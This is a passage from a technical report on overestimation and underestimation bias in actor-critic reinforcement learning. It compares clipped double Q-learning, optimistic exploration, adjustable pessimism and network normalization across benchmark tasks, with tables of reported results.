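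Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call this problem pessimistic underexploration. When the minimum has a false peak, the actor moves to it and then samples from a narrower range of actions, although only more distant actions would show that the peak is false. SAC's reward for randomness keeps the range from shrinking to nothing but does not direct the search beyond the peak. They report that the problem occurs in practice on the Ant task.

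Their agent, Optimistic Actor-Critic, keeps the minimum for training but explores with a higher estimate:

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 + β|Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

At β = 1, this is the higher of the two values. Before each step, the agent shifts its usual distribution of actions, up to a limit, in the direction that raises this estimate fastest. It learned to control the simulated humanoid in fewer steps than the agents it was compared with. However, the bonus depends on the critics' disagreement. If both rate the untried action in the example at 9, the higher estimate is also 9, and the agent has no extra reason to try it.

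### Where repeated updates settle

In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied the long-run effect of underestimation in a problem with two states. In state A, the agent earns 1.1 for staying or 1 for moving to state B. State B has two actions, which both earn 1 and keep the agent there. With a discount factor of 0.99, always staying in A is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Each update adds an independent random error between −1 and 1 to every estimate.

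A *fixed point* is a set of values that the next update reproduces on average. Double Q-learning has three in this problem:

| Value of state A | How often the agent stays |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110.0 | 100% |

At the lowest fixed point, staying appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and leaving appears to be worth 100. The gap is small compared with the errors, so the agent chooses to stay only 62 percent of the time. The average value of its choices is then 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16, the same value used to calculate the worth of staying. At the fixed point of 110, the gap is 10, which is too large for the errors to reverse.

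A run of lucky errors can move the agent away from the lower fixed points, but this can take a long time. When Ren and colleagues simulated the problem 1,000 times, nearly a third of the runs had not found the best solution after 200,000 updates.

A slightly modified version of the problem again gave three fixed points for clipped double Q-learning, where state A has values of 100.491, 101.833 and 101.919. This proves that the rule can settle at more than one fixed point. But the values differ by only about 1.4, so the example does not show that settling at the wrong one does much harm.

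The original problem shows the downside of taking the minimum more clearly. In a calculation done for this report with the same independent errors, clipped double Q-learning has a single fixed point, where state A has a value of 83.5 and the agent stays only 61 percent of the time.

Ren and colleagues explain why by proving that the values at a fixed point are the optimal values of an altered problem, in which each state's average error per update is added to its reward. If the agent always stayed in A, the minimum would deduct 1/3 per step, as though the reward for staying were 0.77. In B, the agent picks whichever of two equally good actions critic 1 rates higher, which offsets half the deduction, as though the reward were 0.83, so B looks better than A even though A is the better state.

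Ordinary Q-learning does no better on this problem. It overrates B by 33 because it takes the higher of two noisy values there, and it also stays in A only about 60 percent of the time. The minimum changes the direction of the error, but both rules do harm because their bias is uneven and favors the state with more equally good actions.

Ren and colleagues counter underestimation by computing a second, cautious estimate from a table of recorded transitions and using it whenever it is higher than the usual target. On Atari games, clipped double Q-learning alone hardly improved on Double DQN, but with this lower bound, clipping improved results in most of the games they tested.

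### Adjusting the size of the deduction

A general rule for adjusting the deduction replaces the minimum with

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − β|Q₁ − Q₂|/2,

which gives the minimum at β = 1 and the average at β = 0. For an action fixed in advance, it deducts βσ√((1 − ρ)/π) on average.

He and Hou's agent uses a fixed β between 0 and 1. Saglam and colleagues draw the weights at random from a range whose lower end falls during training. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods that adjust β as the agent learns. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP) tries several settings and favors those that bring higher returns. Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL) estimates the critics' error and changes β accordingly.

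Chen and colleagues, who measured TD3's shortfall, extend TD error-driven regularization (TDDR), which uses two critics and two actors. Each actor proposes a next action. For each proposal, the agent computes the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the difference between the resulting target and the current value. It then builds the target from the lower of the two critics' values for the action with the smaller error.

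One of their extensions, DASC, mixes this minimum with critic 1's value for the other actor's action. A weight of 1 on the minimum gives TDDR, and a weight of 0 removes the minimum from the target. In the table, each cell gives the average error of the values, followed by the return:

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | TDDR | DASC | DASC's weight on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428; 641 | −187; 3,811 | −235; 4,129 | −139; 5,524 | 0.5 |
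| HalfCheetah | +102; 9,958 | −238; 10,105 | −384; 10,666 | −47; 12,137 | 0 |
| Hopper | +315; 1,712 | −23; 3,197 | −35; 3,631 | −27; 3,665 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | +391; 2,063 | −82; 4,360 | −125; 4,733 | −73; 5,050 | 0.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the better direction of bias depends on the task. The best weight was 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.9 on Hopper, which supports adjusting the deduction to the task. But they describe the HalfCheetah setting as overestimation only relative to TD3, and its values were still 47 below the real returns. The result therefore supports less pessimism on HalfCheetah, but it doesn't show that overestimating the real returns helps.

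The average error is also a poor predictor of the return. On all four tasks, TDDR underestimated more than TD3 but scored higher. DASC was run on five seeds with its weight tuned for each task, so some of its advantage may come from the tuning.

*Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) changes the target in the opposite direction. It keeps the minimum and subtracts α times the critics' standard deviation from it. For two critics, α = 0.2 corresponds to β = 1.2 in the formula above. This setting raised scores by an average of 18.5 percent for TD3 and 18.8 percent for SAC over six tasks.

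These gains are probably somewhat overstated because they come from the best score in each run and the best of four settings of α. The method also trains the actor on feedback from all the critics, such as their average, while TD3 normally uses only critic 1, so the extra penalty may not account for the whole gain. Soffair and Katz describe the critics as independently trained, but their algorithm trains all of them toward a shared target.

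### Recent agents that keep the minimum

Some recent agents perform worse without the minimum. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) introduces an agent whose critics predict a distribution of returns instead of an average. On three locomotion tasks, removing either the minimum or the distributions clearly lowered performance, and removing both lowered it most.

*ADDQ* reports a similar result for a version of SAC with distributional critics. Targets from a single critic or plain double Q-learning performed much worse than those from clipped double Q-learning. The paper's correction improved both weaker targets, but not enough to make them competitive with clipping.

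The choice is less clear for agents with normalized networks. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) found normalization critical to its agent, especially on complex tasks such as controlling a humanoid. It tests a plain average of the critics as one of the alternatives to its standard target.

### A comparison of 64 designs

The most systematic comparison comes from Nauman and colleagues, who modified SAC in three ways:

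- To control the critics' values, they used the minimum, TOP, GPL or none of these.
- To regularize the networks, they used layer normalization, spectral normalization (which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input), weight decay (which keeps weights small) or none of these.
- To keep the networks able to learn, they used periodic resets to new random weights, a different activation function, a different optimizer or none of these.

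They tested all 64 combinations on seven locomotion and control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and seven manipulation tasks from MetaWorld. They ran each combination with ten seeds, at both 2 and 16 updates per step, and measured overestimation against the average return of five rollouts.

Layer normalization, spectral normalization and resets reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Once an agent had normalization or resets, taking the minimum of the critics or adding GPL usually lowered its performance. TOP was an exception on the DeepMind tasks.

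The effect of taking the minimum depended on the task. Nauman and colleagues conclude that it helps in DeepMind locomotion but significantly lowers performance in MetaWorld manipulation. On the DeepMind task where a one-legged robot hops, it hurt performance in a way that no other technique could offset. On two tasks with a simulated dog, how the agent handled the critics' values hardly mattered once it had layer normalization and resets.

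Layer normalization was essential for the dog tasks but did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization worked better.

### Averaging the critics in a larger network

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) built on this comparison in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* to design an agent called BRO. It is based on SAC and still has two critics, but both the target and the actor use the critics' average. The critics have about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size, with layer normalization after each fully connected layer. BRO also uses weight decay, resets, ten updates per step and a separate actor that explores optimistically.

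In tests of individual components on ten tasks, restoring the minimum was among the three most damaging changes, along with shrinking the network and reducing the number of updates to one per step. For comparison, removing the optimistic actor reduced performance by about 10 percent. Dropping the minimum helped most early in training and in smaller networks.

A comparison of network designs on the dog tasks shows how much the average depends on the rest of the agent. All three versions in the table average their critics:

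| Network | Average value during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's, with layer normalization | 58 | 764 |
| With spectral normalization | 154 | 74 |
| Plain | 120,000 | 167 |

Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so no discounted return can exceed 100. Values of 120,000 are far too high, and even an average of 154 is implausible unless SAC's bonus for randomness accounts for the excess. Taking the average did not prevent overestimation in the plain network. The network with spectral normalization had much lower values but scored worse, so overestimation was not the only problem.

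Nauman and colleagues tried several network designs and sizes in ordinary SAC, but even the best version reached only about 25 percent of the maximum performance, compared with more than 90 percent for BRO. The two agents differ in several ways besides the minimum, so this gap does not show how much taking the minimum lowers performance.

Normalization does not always help much. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) tested layer normalization, spectral normalization, weight decay and resets in a SAC agent with a very small actor, and none improved its performance much. An actor that is too small may benefit little from better critics.

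Normalization can also introduce errors. Batch normalization rescales a layer's activity using statistics from a batch of data. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) examined critics that keep these layers in training mode while evaluating the actor's new actions. The statistics then still reflect the recorded actions, and both the mean and the variance of the error in the critic's values rose significantly. Twin critics with this setting would share this mismatch between statistics and actions.

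### Which alternatives reduce the common error

Most ways of combining critics leave the common error as it is. The table separates them from methods that change what each critic learns:

| Method | Private error | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the weight β | Deducts more or less for it | Unchanged |
| Averaging N critics | Divides its variance by N | Unchanged |
| Minimum of a random pair (REDQ) | Deducts for it as twin critics do | Unchanged |
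| Normalization or weight decay | Can reduce it | Can reduce it |
| Larger critics | Can reduce it | Can reduce it if the data are informative |
| Resets | Replaces it with new private error | Can remove errors left by old targets |
| Optimistic exploration | Uses it to choose what to try | Can correct it through new rewards |

Averaging does little to reduce error when the critics' errors are highly correlated. At ρ = 0.9, the average of two critics has an error with a standard deviation of 0.97σ, and adding more critics can't bring it below 0.95σ. If an actor picks the action with the highest average among ten equally good ones, it overestimates that action's value by 1.50σ, compared with 1.54σ for a single critic. If BRO's critics are this strongly correlated, averaging cannot be keeping its values low, so its critics must make smaller errors to begin with. The comparison of networks supports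 this explanation.

REDQ's random pairs have a similar limit. Drawing many different pairs during training averages out some of the chance variation between its critics, but every pair contains the error that all the critics share.

Normalization can reduce the error the two critics share because it changes how each one extrapolates. Layer normalization rescales a layer's n activations so that, as a vector, they have length about √n before any learned scaling. If the critic's last step is a weighted sum of these activations with weights w, its value cannot exceed |w|√n plus a constant, however unusual the action is. Without normalization, the activations can keep growing in both critics at once as the input moves away from the data.

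The rollout measurements from the comparison of 64 designs are evidence that this matters in practice. The common error includes any error that both critics have on average, so less overestimation without a minimum means that this part has shrunk. The limit is not absolute, because the weights w can still grow. Normalization also adds no information about actions missing from the data.

Larger critics can reduce a different part of the shared error, the part that arises when a network's features cannot distinguish two states. Resets remove the effects of old, inflated targets from the networks' weights, but the retrained critics can repeat an error if the replay buffer lacks the data to correct it.

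These methods can be useful without lowering the error correlation. If normalization halves both the common and the private error, ρ stays at 0.9, but the overestimate at the action the actor chooses also halves.
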